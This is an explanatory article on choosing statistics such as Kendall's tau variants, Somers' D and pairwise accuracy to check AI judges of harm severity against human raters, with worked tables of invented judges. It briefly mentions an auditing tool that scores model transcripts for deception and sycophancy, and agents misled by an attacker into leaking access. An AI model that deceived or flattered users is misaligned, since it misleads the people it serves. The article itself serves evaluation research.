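# Choosing between Kendall's tau and weighted kappa to check AI judges of harm severity against human raters

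## Checking an AI judge's harm grades against human ratings

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output against a rubric, a written set of scoring rules. Developers use AI judges in safety testing because a test run can produce far more text than people can read. Many judges grade harm on an ordered severity scale, such as 0 to 3 or 1 to 5. To check whether the grades can be trusted, researchers ask people to rate a sample of the same outputs and then measure how well the judge's grades match the human ratings. They often report the result as a single number.

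Kendall's tau and weighted kappa are common statistics for comparing an AI judge's harm grades with human ratings. Kendall's tau measures how closely the judge's ranking of the outputs matches the human raters' ranking. Weighted kappa measures how closely they agree on the level of each output, counting large errors more heavily than small ones. A judge can do well on either statistic and badly on the other, so the choice between them can determine whether the judge looks fit for use.

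Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, is one example of how these judges are used. An auditor model holds simulated conversations with the model under test, and a judge model then scores each transcript on several dimensions, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and use the mean scores to compare models. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so how a judge scores transcripts can affect what the company learns about a new model.

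### Why harm comes in levels

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that safety evaluations typically treat an output as either safe or unsafe. Very different outcomes can therefore get the same label. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) describes two AI agents (models that act through tools such as email and file storage) that an attacker has misled. One saves the attacker's note in a private file, while the other gives an outsider lasting access to a sensitive document. A binary test records both as "attack succeeded". Owiredu-Ashley's scale instead has seven levels, from L0 for no harmful effect to L6 for a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

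Severity grades can also reveal differences between models that give harmful responses at similar rates. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on prompts that combine images and text. Qwen3VL-235B gave harmful responses to 11.3% of the prompts and Claude 4 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, to 11.9%. But the average severity of those harmful responses, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 60.6 for the Qwen model and 47.8 for Claude.

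In some products, the severity grade determines whether an output passes. Microsoft's evaluators for developers grade violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content from 0 to 7, and by default an output fails at 4 or above. A judge that graded one level too high would fail every output that deserved a 3, even if it ranked all the outputs correctly.

The meaning of a severity level depends entirely on the rubric. The table shows two severity scales side by side. One comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which studied advice on health and money. Shi and colleagues apply the other to the harm a prompt could lead to.

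| Level | *Safe for Whom?* (1 to 7) | *MME-Safety* (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not used | No harm |
| 1 | Negligible | Low: minor and reversible |
| 2 | Minor: small loss, brief inconvenience | Low |
| 3 | Minor to moderate: financial stress, temporary setbacks | Low |
| 4 | Moderate: substantial strain, recovery possible | Medium: irreversible but not fatal |
| 5 | Serious: job loss, major debt | Medium |
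| 6 | Severe: serious injury, bankruptcy | Medium |
| 7 | Catastrophic: death, permanent disability, financial ruin | High: fatal or disastrous |
| 8–10 | not used | High |

Permanent disability gets the top grade in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it belongs somewhere between 4 and 6 because it is irreversible without being fatal. Scales can even run in opposite directions within one study. Kempermann and colleagues have their judge combine severity with the likelihood of harm and the quality of the safeguards into an overall safety score, which runs the opposite way from severity, from 1 for "highly dangerous" to 7 for "exceptionally safe". Anyone comparing a judge with human raters should first check that a 7 means the same thing to both.

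Grades of this kind are ordinal, meaning that the order of the levels is known but the distances between them are not. On the *MME-Safety* scale, the step from 3 to 4 crosses from reversible to irreversible harm, while levels 4 and 5 share a single description. Nothing in the rubric makes these two steps equal, but an average severity score treats them as equal, as does any statistic that applies a fixed penalty per level of error.

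### What a validation study collects

A validation study needs a sample of outputs, each with a harm level assigned by human raters and another assigned by the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies of medical AI and places this comparison last of three steps, after writing the rubric and setting up the judge. The choices researchers make at this step limit what they can learn from any statistic later.

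One choice is how to combine several human ratings into a single reference. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), five people rated 36 items on nine 7-point dimensions, including perceived harm, and wrote a short reason for each rating. The researchers used these ratings and reasons to calibrate the judge, then compared its scores with the mean of the five human ratings on a held-out set. A judge that gives only whole numbers can't exactly match a mean such as 3.4. A majority vote gives a whole number but hides the ratings of people who disagreed. The choice can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

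Researchers also have to choose how much detail to ask of the human raters. The judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026) grades the severity of counseling dialogues on levels up to 5, but the two experts who checked it said only whether each of 100 dialogues was harmful. Their answers can test whether the judge separates harmful dialogues from harmless ones, but not whether it grades the harmful ones correctly. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare their judge with experts, which they call a fundamental limitation of their study.

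### Association and agreement

Raters can put people in the same order without ever giving anyone the same score, a problem psychologists recognized long before language models existed. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, illustrate it with three imaginary raters who score ten counselors for empathy on a 9-point scale. The first rater gives scores from 1 to 5, the second gives every counselor two points more than the first, and the third gives every counselor four points more than the first.

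These raters show perfect association and no exact agreement. Association is the tendency of two raters to order items alike, even if their levels differ. Agreement is the tendency to give the same item the same level. (Tinsley and Weiss call the former "reliability" and define it a little more strictly, since they also want the distances between scores to correspond. On an ordinal scale, where distances have no fixed meaning, only the order remains.)

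Raters can also give similar scores but order the cases very differently. In another example from Tinsley and Weiss, three raters use only the scores 3, 4 and 5. Their scores lie within a point of one another for seven of the ten counselors, but their orderings have almost nothing in common. Tinsley and Weiss count this as high agreement, although all three raters give the same score to only one counselor, so they are clearly giving credit for close scores. The raters aren't necessarily careless, because the counselors would be hard to put in order if they really were much alike. Chatbot outputs are hard to order by harm for the same reason when nearly all of them are harmless.

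They consider a measure of association enough when an investigator cares only about the relative order of the people rated. If the points on the scale have meaning of their own, they say the investigator must also report agreement. Li and colleagues take much the same view of AI judges and want readers to interpret association and agreement figures separately.

Recent safety work does not always do this. Shi and colleagues had 35 annotators label 20 samples each to check GPT-4o, the judge in *MME-Safety*. They converted the judge's 0-to-10 harm scores for responses into relative rankings and compared pairs, because people use absolute scales differently. This is a sensible precaution, but it tests only association. A judge that scored every response a point too high would do just as well on this test. Such a shift would preserve the gap between the Qwen model and Claude but make the figures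 of 60.6 and 47.8 wrong.

Kempermann and colleagues rely even more on the level of the judge's grades. Their main result is that the grade for advice to highly vulnerable users falls from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") once the judge can see the user's circumstances. Good association between the judge's grades and human ratings would be enough to show that the grade falls, but describing the advice as "safe" or "somewhat unsafe" requires the judge to agree with human raters on the grades themselves.

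### Three judges and a hundred outputs

In an invented example, human raters graded 100 outputs for severity on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 3 (worst). They placed 60 outputs at level 0, 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 8 at level 3. These shares are the prevalence of each level in the sample. Prevalence matters because a judge can match many human grades by chance or by always giving the most common grade. A judge that answered 0 every time would match the humans on 60 outputs.

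Because the scale has so few levels, a rater often gives two outputs the same grade, which is called a tie. A hundred outputs form 4,950 pairs, and the human raters tie 2,054 of them, about two in five. The human ratings give a judge no order to reproduce for those pairs.

Three AI judges now grade the same outputs. An agreement table counts the outputs that received each pair of human and judge levels. Exact matches lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The totals along the edges, called marginals, show how often each rater uses each level, regardless of which outputs receive it.

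Judge A grades everything one level too high, except that it cannot go above 3.

| Human level | Judge A: 0 | Judge A: 1 | Judge A: 2 | Judge A: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

Only 8 of Judge A's grades match the human raters' grades. Judge A has an offset, a steady tendency to grade higher or lower than the humans. It still orders the outputs as they do, except that the cap keeps it from distinguishing level 2 from level 3.

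Judge B is right every time, except that it calls 4 of the 8 worst outputs harmless.

| Human level | Judge B: 0 | Judge B: 1 | Judge B: 2 | Judge B: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 64 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 100 |

Here 96 grades match, and the judge's overall distribution of grades looks close to the human one. The four errors are as large as the scale allows, and they fall on the outputs a safety team most needs to find.

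Judge C gives 0 to everything the humans rated 0 or 1, and 3 to everything they rated 2 or 3.

| Human level | Judge C: 0 | Judge C: 1 | Judge C: 2 | Judge C: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

This judge's grades match the human ratings on 68 outputs. It never grades a milder output as more harmful than a worse one, but it gives the same grade to mild problems and no problem, and the same grade to serious problems and the worst ones.

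Real AI judges show milder versions of the faults in Judges A and B. Owiredu-Ashley had three recent models grade 188 records of agent behavior and compared their grades with those of a fixed program instead of human raters. On average, GPT-5.5 graded 0.20 of a level higher than the program, Claude Opus 4.8 0.30 higher and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.01 higher. At the top of the scale, however, all three judges graded too low, giving L4 to every case that the program had put at L6. There were only three such cases, so they barely affected the averages.

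Suppose a developer counts the outputs at level 2 or above before releasing a model. The human raters put 20 outputs in that range. Judge C puts the same 20 there, Judge A puts 40 there, and Judge B puts 16 there because it grades four of the worst as harmless. If the developer wants a person to read the eight worst outputs, Judge A's top group includes all eight, along with twelve milder ones, while Judge B ranks four of the eight at the bottom.

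## Kendall's tau: do judge and humans order outputs alike?

Judge B's four misses rank below 32 outputs that the human raters considered milder. Kendall's tau measures such mistakes by comparing outputs two at a time. A pair is concordant if the judge and the humans grade the same output as more harmful, and discordant if they grade different outputs as more harmful. If either the judge or the humans give both outputs the same grade, the pair counts as neither.

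Every version of tau subtracts the number of discordant pairs from the number of concordant pairs. The versions differ in what they divide this difference by, and that choice greatly changes the result on a scale with only four levels.

### From rankings to ties

Kendall (1938) proposed tau in *A new measure of rank correlation* to compare two rankings of the same objects. Gustav Fechner and others had discussed the idea around 1900, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Kendall tau metric*. Without ties, tau is the probability that the two rankings put a randomly chosen pair of objects in the same order, minus the probability that they put it in opposite orders. It runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when the rankings are identical. A tau of 0.4 therefore means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%.

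Kendall's tau can be lower than Spearman's coefficient for the same rankings. In an example from Rider's *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data* (1952), two people rank five objects and order three of the ten pairs differently. Tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4, while Spearman's coefficient, which is calculated from the squared differences between ranks, is 0.6. A tau of 0.4 is therefore not necessarily worse than a Spearman correlation of 0.6. This matters when comparing studies, because many report coefficients other than tau. Li and colleagues, for example, found a median correlation of 0.69 across 13 studies of medical AI judges, ten of which used Pearson's coefficient and three Spearman's.

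Ties complicate the use of Kendall's tau. *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (Kendall, 1945) compares two ways of handling them, one from Woodbury and one from the statistician who published as "Student". *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) explains that the two suit different situations.

Woodbury's version of tau assumes a true order without ties and an observer who sometimes fails to tell items apart. The observer should have ordered every pair, so every pair stays in the denominator. Kendall later named this version tau-a. Its value is the average tau over all the ways of breaking the observer's ties. In Urbano and Marrero's example, an observer ties three of six items. The six ways of ordering those three give taus between 0.2 and 0.6, with an average of 0.4, which equals tau-a.

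Student's version, now called tau-b, compares two observers when the true order is not known. Either observer may tie some items, and the denominator adjusts separately for each observer's ties.

A check of an AI judge fits neither situation very well. The human grades serve as the standard, as in Woodbury's version, but they include many ties. Many of those ties may be correct. Two outputs at level 0 may be equally harmless, and if they are, a good judge should tie them too. Urbano and Marrero note that Kendall did not work out this case, and neither tau-a nor tau-b gives a judge credit for a correct tie.

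### Judge B by hand

Judge B's 100 outputs fall into five groups. Four contain the outputs it graded correctly: 60 at level 0, 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 4 at level 3. The fifth contains the 4 outputs it missed. Multiplying the sizes of two groups gives the number of pairs with one output from each.

| Kind of pair | Where it comes from | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant (P) | Two correctly graded outputs at different levels | 2,528 |
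| Discordant (Q) | A missed output and one at level 1 or 2: 4 × 32 | 128 |
| Tied only by the judge (J) | A missed output and a harmless one: 4 × 60 | 240 |
| Tied only by the humans (H) | A missed output and a correctly graded one at level 3: 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Tied by both | Two outputs from the same group | 2,038 |
| All pairs (N) | 100 × 99 / 2 | 4,950 |

The concordant count is the sum of six products: 60 × 20, 60 × 12, 60 × 4, 20 × 12, 20 × 4 and 12 × 4. Subtracting the 128 discordant pairs leaves 2,400. Dividing by all 4,950 pairs gives a tau-a of 0.48.

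The humans rank one output above the other in 2,896 pairs (P + Q + J), and the judge does so in 2,672 (P + Q + H). Tau-b divides by the geometric mean of these two numbers (the square root of their product), which is about 2,782. This gives a tau-b of 0.86.

The next table compares these with three related statistics. In the formula for tau-c, n is the number of outputs and m is the number of levels in use, here 4. If the raters use different numbers of levels, m is the smaller number. The last column gives the score of a judge that matches every human grade.

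| Statistic | Formula | Judge B | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (P − Q) / N | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Tau-b | (P − Q) / √((P + Q + J) × (P + Q + H)) | 0.86 | 1 |
| Stuart's tau-c | 2(P − Q) / (n² × (m − 1) / m) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | (P − Q) / (P + Q) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Somers' D, humans as the standard | (P − Q) / (P + Q + J) | 0.83 | 1 |

The tau-a of 0.48 looks low mainly because the humans gave so many outputs the same rating. Even a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would only reach 0.59.

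Stuart's tau-c adjusts for the size of the table as well as for ties. A perfect match scores 1 only if the outputs are spread evenly over the levels, and severity samples rarely are. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) omits the factor of 2 from the formula, which halves every value. The manual for the statistics package SAS, *The FREQ Procedure*, also omits it, but SAS counts each pair twice, so its values are correct.

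Gamma makes Judge B look better than it is because it drops every tied pair, including the 240 in which the judge gave one of the worst outputs the same rating as a harmless one.

Somers' D is perhaps the easiest statistic to explain to someone deciding whether to use the judge. It considers only the pairs that the humans put in order. Judge B orders 87% of those pairs the same way, orders 4% the opposite way, and ties the rest, so D is about 0.83. Unlike tau-b, Somers' D treats the two raters differently, which seems reasonable when one of them is the reference. If the judge were the reference instead, D would be 0.90. Tau-b is the geometric mean of these two values.

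The same hundred outputs can therefore yield anything from 0.48 to 0.90, and readers of a paper that reports only "Kendall's tau" have to guess which version it used. Tau-b is a fair guess if the researchers worked in Python, because the widely used SciPy library computes tau-b by default and has no option for tau-a.

### Order without distance

If Judge B used the labels 0, 1, 10 and 100 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, tau would stay the same because no pair would change its order. This holds for any relabelling that keeps the levels distinct and in the same order. Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores, can change under such a relabelling.

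An offset is a relabelling of this kind, so it lowers tau only when it merges levels, as Judge A's does at the top of the scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports rank correlation because its purpose is to rank systems. It also reports the average size of the judge's error, to catch a judge that is always too strict.

Tau also doesn't directly account for the size of an error. A discordant pair counts once, whether the humans placed the two outputs one level apart or three. For example, two variations on Judge B both have a tau-b of 0.95. The first gives the four missed outputs a 1 instead of a 0, so it still rates half of the worst outputs as mild. The second grades all the worst outputs correctly but rates four of the level-1 outputs as harmless. Most safety teams would be alarmed only by the first.

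The scores match because of how many other outputs each mistake affects. Moving a level-1 output down to 0 ties it with 60 harmless outputs. Moving a level-3 output down to 1 ties it with 20 outputs and puts it below 12 others. How much a mistake lowers tau depends on the mix of outputs in the sample, and only loosely on how serious the mistake is.

Still, there is a good argument for leaving distances out. Rider lists four men whose successive heights differ by 2 inches, 1 inch and 4 inches. Ranking them turns each gap into one step, which discards real measurements. But Rider adds that people can also rank things they cannot measure, such as intelligence or the beauty of a design, and severity of harm looks more like beauty than like height. Severity rubrics give no distances and tau doesn't need them, whereas a statistic that penalizes a three-level error three times as much as a one-level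 error relies on a measurement that nobody has made.

The order of the levels is enough to show that rating a 3 as a 0 is worse than rating it as a 1, since 1 lies between them. In the example, tau-b reflects this by rising from 0.86 if the judge gives the four missed outputs a 0 to 0.95 if it gives them a 1 and 0.99 if it gives them a 2. But order alone can't show that rating a 3 as a 1 is worse than rating a 1 as a 0. That depends on what the rubric says about each level, which tau doesn't use. So the defense above works against arbitrary numerical penalties, but it doesn't show that the size of an error is unimportant.

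AP correlation, a weighted version of tau that Urbano and Marrero extend to rankings with ties, penalizes mistakes near the top of a ranking more heavily. In one of their examples, with six items and most of the disorder near the top, tau is 0.6 and AP correlation is 0.32. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) mentions another variant that compares only the top few items of each list. Such measures could suit a team that reads only the outputs its judge grades as worst. However, they depend on an item's place in the ranking, not on how many levels the judge was off by.

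### Which outputs to compare with which

A validation sample usually contains responses from several models to several prompts. Researchers can compute tau over all the responses or within smaller groups, and the results measure different things. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe four options in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. Deutsch and colleagues describe the same four under different names.

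| Version | What tau compares | Name in Gao and colleagues | Name in Deutsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Every output with every other output | Global | No grouping |
| Within-prompt | Different models' responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts | Input | Group by item |
| Within-model | One model's responses to different prompts, averaged over models | Item | Group by system |
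| Model-level | The models' mean grades | System | System |

The word "item" means opposite things in the two papers, so a reader who sees "item-level tau" needs to check the definition.

The choice of grouping can matter more than the choice of coefficient. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic ways of scoring text, 18 of them based on language models, by how well they matched human scores. On a dataset of news summaries, any two ways of calculating the match produced different rankings, and changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing only the coefficient did.

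Pooled tau can be high even if the judge only recognizes dangerous topics. For example, suppose humans grade two responses to a prompt about cleaning products 0 and 1, and two responses to a prompt about explosives 2 and 3. A judge that never reads the responses gives 0 to anything about cleaning and 3 to anything about explosives. Four of the six pairs are concordant and the judge ties the other two, so pooled tau-b is 0.82. Within each prompt, the judge gives only ties, so tau-b is undefined.

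Machine translation researchers have deliberately built scorers like this. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics, one of which sees the source sentence but not the translation, and so gives every translation of a sentence the same score. A sound evaluation method should rank this metric near the bottom. A harm judge can be tested the same way, by running it on the prompts alone and measuring how much of its pooled tau remains.

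Within-prompt tau removes this advantage because it only compares responses to the same request. It is the better check on whether a judge can distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer to the same request. But each prompt has only a handful of responses, and if all the models refuse, there may be no order to find.

Pooled tau is still useful. A team looking for the worst transcripts in a large, varied batch needs a judge that can compare outputs across prompts.

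Model-level tau suits researchers who use Petri to compare models by their mean scores. They need the judge to put the models in the right order, and errors on single transcripts matter less if they cancel out in the average. This cancellation can be large. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results for BLEU, an older measure that scores a translation by its word overlap with a reference. For translation into English, BLEU's Pearson correlation with human scores was above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across individual segments. So a high model-level figure is weak evidence that a judge can grade a single output.

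A judge can be consistent with itself and still rank models differently from humans. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), the judge, Qwen3 235B, ranked models by comparing their answers with those of one fixed model, the anchor. It also ranked them by comparing every model with every other. Averaged over different anchors, tau between the two kinds of ranking was 0.90, but tau between the anchor-based rankings and the human ranking was only 0.415. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.415 means that the judge and the humans agreed on the order of about 71% of the pairs of models.

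Model-level tau also rests on very few pairs. The 14 models in Petri's first trial make 91, against 4,950 for a hundred outputs. With only four models, as Rider's tables show, a judge that ordered them at random would reach a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six. The datasets that Gao and colleagues used had between 5 and 16 systems each, and model-level tau was the worst of their twelve measures at telling one scoring method from another. The average p-value for a difference between two methods was 0.381, compared with 0.125 for pooled tau. (Lower is better here, since a small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference.)

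Averaging also makes tau depend on the distances between severity levels, which it doesn't when it compares grades of individual outputs. Suppose one model's four outputs are graded 0, 0, 0 and 3, and another's are all graded 1. The means are 0.75 and 1, so the second model looks more harmful. If the rubric had labelled its top level 10 instead of 3, the first model's mean would be 2.5 and the order would reverse. An equal offset for every model would still leave the order unchanged.

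## How ties distort tau on scales with few levels

Two models rarely have the same mean grade, so ties matter little when tau is used to compare models. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that produce charts, uses tau-b to compare its judge's leaderboard with the human one and calls the statistic "robust", which is reasonable for comparing models. But grades of single outputs often tie on a scale with four or five levels, and the choice between versions of tau can then decide which of two judges looks better.

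### Why severity grades tie so often

The share of pairs a rater ties is roughly the sum of the squares of each level's share of the ratings. A rater who used four levels equally often would tie about a quarter of all pairs, and one who used them less evenly would tie more. In severity samples, ratings are far from evenly spread across the levels. The human raters in the 100-output example tied 41% of pairs, and if they had rated 95 of the outputs harmless, they would have tied at least 90%.

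Deutsch and colleagues found many ties in machine translation scores, which add up the errors that expert translators mark in each translation. For English to German, 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence had the same human score. In three quarters of those ties, neither translation contained an error. They expect ties to become more common as translation systems improve. Ties in harm ratings should also become more common as models get safer.

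Automatic scorers differ widely in how often they tie. Metric-X, a model that outputs decimal scores, tied 0.7% of the English–German pairs, while GPT-4, prompted for a score, tied 70%. An AI judge that picks a level from a rubric will have a tie rate closer to GPT-4's.

### One wrong pair or six

Deutsch and colleagues use six items to show how ties affect tau. Humans score the items 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and two automatic scorers rate the same items.

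| | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Wrong pairs, out of 15 | 1 | 6 |
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Somers' D, humans as the standard | 0.78 | 1 |

The first scorer swaps the last two items and gets everything else right. The second orders those two correctly but also ranks the four items that the humans tied, which accounts for all six of its wrong pairs. Tau-b is nearly the same for both scorers, and tau-a is higher for the second. Somers' D is perfect for the second scorer because it leaves out every pair that the humans tied, which is a drawback.

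Whether the second scorer is worse depends on the job. If these were harm grades, a reviewer using the second scorer's grades would go straight to the worst output, while one using the first scorer's would not. But the second scorer would also give a harmless output a 3. Counting six errors against one gives a false distinction between two harmless outputs the same weight as putting the worst output in second place.

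### When tau is undefined

If either the judge or the human raters give every output in a group the same grade, tau-b is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Researchers who average tau over prompts usually leave such groups out, and Deutsch and colleagues found that this rewards a scorer for producing ties on the hard groups. When they sorted Metric-X's decimal scores into a few equal bands, many sentences had no tau-b and dropped out, and the average over the rest rose by a wide margin.

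The omission had also affected comparisons in which nobody was trying to exploit it. MaTESe, a scorer that often gives tied scores, had a higher average tau-b than Metric-X (0.281 against 0.270), but its average covered 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences that both averages included, Metric-X scored 0.296.

In a harm evaluation, the groups that drop out can be the ones where the judge missed a harmful response. Suppose humans grade four responses to a prompt 0, 0, 0 and 3. A judge that grades all four 0 has missed the dangerous response, but its tau-b is undefined for this prompt because its grades are all tied, so the miss doesn't lower its average. A judge that grades them 0, 0, 1 and 1 does better, since it ranks the dangerous response above two of the others, but its tau-b of 0.58 probably lowers its average.

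Counting an undefined value as 0 would close the loophole, but it would also penalize a judge that ties four responses the humans also tied. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses this convention for kappa, which is undefined when both raters give the same single grade to every response. Somers' D, with the humans as the standard, gives the all-zero judge in the example a 0 and is undefined only for prompts where the humans rated every response the same. An average of any of these statistics means little unless the researchers also report how many prompts it covers.

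### Credit for correct ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing tau with pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the judge gets right. A pair counts as correct only if the judge and the humans put it in the same order or both tie it. Judge B from the earlier example has 2,528 concordant pairs and 2,038 that both sides tie, so its pairwise accuracy is 4,566 / 4,950, or 0.92. The measure is always defined. It also clearly separates the two scorers in the six-item example, giving 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

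The weakness of pairwise accuracy is that a judge can earn most of the credit by rating every output the same. On the English–German data, a scorer that tied every pair reached 0.534, and the best of 17 real scorers reached only 0.605. In a safety sample where 95% of outputs are harmless, a judge that always answered 0 would score at least 0.90. Pairwise accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the constant judge's score is reported with it.

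Breaking the number into parts helps. Deutsch and colleagues suggest calculating separately how well a scorer predicts ties and how well it predicts order. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges in research on occupations, recommends three figures: accuracy with ties included, accuracy on the comparisons the judge decides, and the share it decides. The next table applies these ideas to the three invented judges and to one that always answers 0.

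| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 | undefined |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Pairs ordered by humans that the judge also orders | 97% | 92% | 55% | 0% |
| Correct order, among those pairs | 100% | 95% | 100% | – |
| Judge's ties that the humans share | 96% | 89% | 61% | 41% |

Judge C ties 45% of the pairs that the human raters ordered, while Judge B orders far more pairs but reverses one in twenty of them. A single coefficient combines these two faults, although a team might reasonably tolerate one and not the other.

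Like tau, pairwise accuracy doesn't account for the size of an error. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, which Deutsch co-wrote two years after *Ties Matter*, tested this with artificial scorers that each detected one type of translation error perfectly. Their pairwise accuracy correlated at 0.66 with the number of errors of that type, but at only 0.30 with the weight human raters gave each one. In another test, pairwise accuracy ranked two new rounds of human ratings fifth and eighth against automatic scorers, though one would expect people to match other people best. The paper's proposed replacement ranked them first and second, but it calculates Pearson's correlation from the differences between scores, so it doesn't suit an ordinal severity scale.

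### Tie calibration and its costs

A scorer that outputs decimals almost never ties two items exactly, so pairwise accuracy is an unfair measure of it. Metric-X scored 0.325, well below the scorer that ties everything. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats two items as tied if their scores differ by no more than a threshold, ε (epsilon). The algorithm tries every difference between two scores in the data as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. For Metric-X the best ε was 0.04, which raised its accuracy to 0.605 and put it first.

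The same procedure would let researchers compare a judge that grades from 0 to 100 with humans who use four levels, but it has several drawbacks.

- The algorithm picks the threshold on the same data that it then uses to score the judge, and the threshold may not suit other data. For Chinese to English, humans tied 23% of pairs in the 2021 data and 41% in the 2022 data, and the best ε for one year worked poorly for the other. It held up better for English to German.
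- The ties don't add up to a ranking. With an ε of 1, a score of 1 ties with 2 and 2 ties with 3, but 3 still ranks above 1.
- A fixed ε assumes that a gap of a given size means the same everywhere on the scale. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. For harm it is doubtful, because five points near the harmless end may be noise while five points higher up separate two kinds of injury.
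- Calibration can rescue a useless scorer. One called REUSE had a tau-b of −0.07, slightly worse than guessing. After calibration its accuracy rose from 0.319 to 0.534, the same as tying everything.

There is little to calibrate when the judge already uses the same four levels as the human raters. An ε of 1 would treat neighboring levels as ties, which defeats the purpose of grading severity.

### Accept or reject against 0 to 100

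A judge's answer format largely determines how often it gives tied scores. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects tau. They had three AI judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-30B) score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats.

Three of the formats rate one response at a time: accept or reject, a 1-to-5 rating and a 0-to-100 score. In the "anchored" format, the judge compares each response with one fixed response to the same prompt, and in the "tournament" format, it compares every pair of responses to a prompt. The purpose was to choose training data by keeping the top-scored response to each prompt and breaking ties at random. The results are DeepSeek's.

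| Format | Pairs tied | Prompts with a tie for first place | Tau-b | Tau-a | Top pick is a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50% | 78% | 0.548 | 0.222 | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 24% | 60% | 0.527 | 0.344 | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 14% | 45% | 0.515 | 0.384 | 60.7% |
| Anchored | 37% | 23% | 0.401 | 0.315 | 52.6% |
| Tournament | 7% | 5% | 0.336 | 0.304 | 54.4% |

The yes/no format has the highest tau-b but the lowest tau-a. Tau-a ranks it correctly for this task, since the yes/no format also finds a best response least often. Picking at random would find one 35.7% of the time. Qwen's results are similar, except that the 1-to-5 rating narrowly beats yes/no on tau-b. With Nemotron, the weakest judge, yes/no again has the highest tau-b, but the two comparative formats have the lowest tau-a.

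Gondara and colleagues use three responses to explain the reversal. The reference ranks a above b above c, and a yes/no judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Two of the three pairs are concordant and the judge ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3. Tau-b divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs the reference orders (three) and the number the judge orders (two), so it is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

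A user who has to choose one response must break the tie between a and b at random. Tau is 1 if a comes first and 1/3 if b does. Tau-a equals the average of these, 2/3, so it matches the agreement the user will get on average. Tau-b is about 0.82, which overstates that agreement.

The denominator may not be the whole explanation. Tau-b is the geometric mean of the two versions of Somers' D, and neither can exceed 1, so tau-b on any one prompt can't exceed the square root of the Somers' D that takes the reference as the standard. Gondara and colleagues report an average Somers' D of 0.261 for DeepSeek's yes/no verdicts. The square root of that is 0.51, but the average tau-b is 0.548, so the two averages can't cover the same prompts. Most likely, tau-b was undefined on prompts where the judge accepted everything or rejected everything, and those prompts were left out of its average, which is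 the loophole Deutsch and colleagues described. The yes/no figures for the other two judges show the same mismatch.

Gondara and colleagues recommend tau-a, Somers' D or the top-pick rate for checking a judge that selects responses. IWSLT's Speech Translation Metrics track, a contest for programs that score translated speech, still uses tau-b to measure how well a program picks the best translation of a source. The distortion from ties will be small there if most programs output decimal scores.

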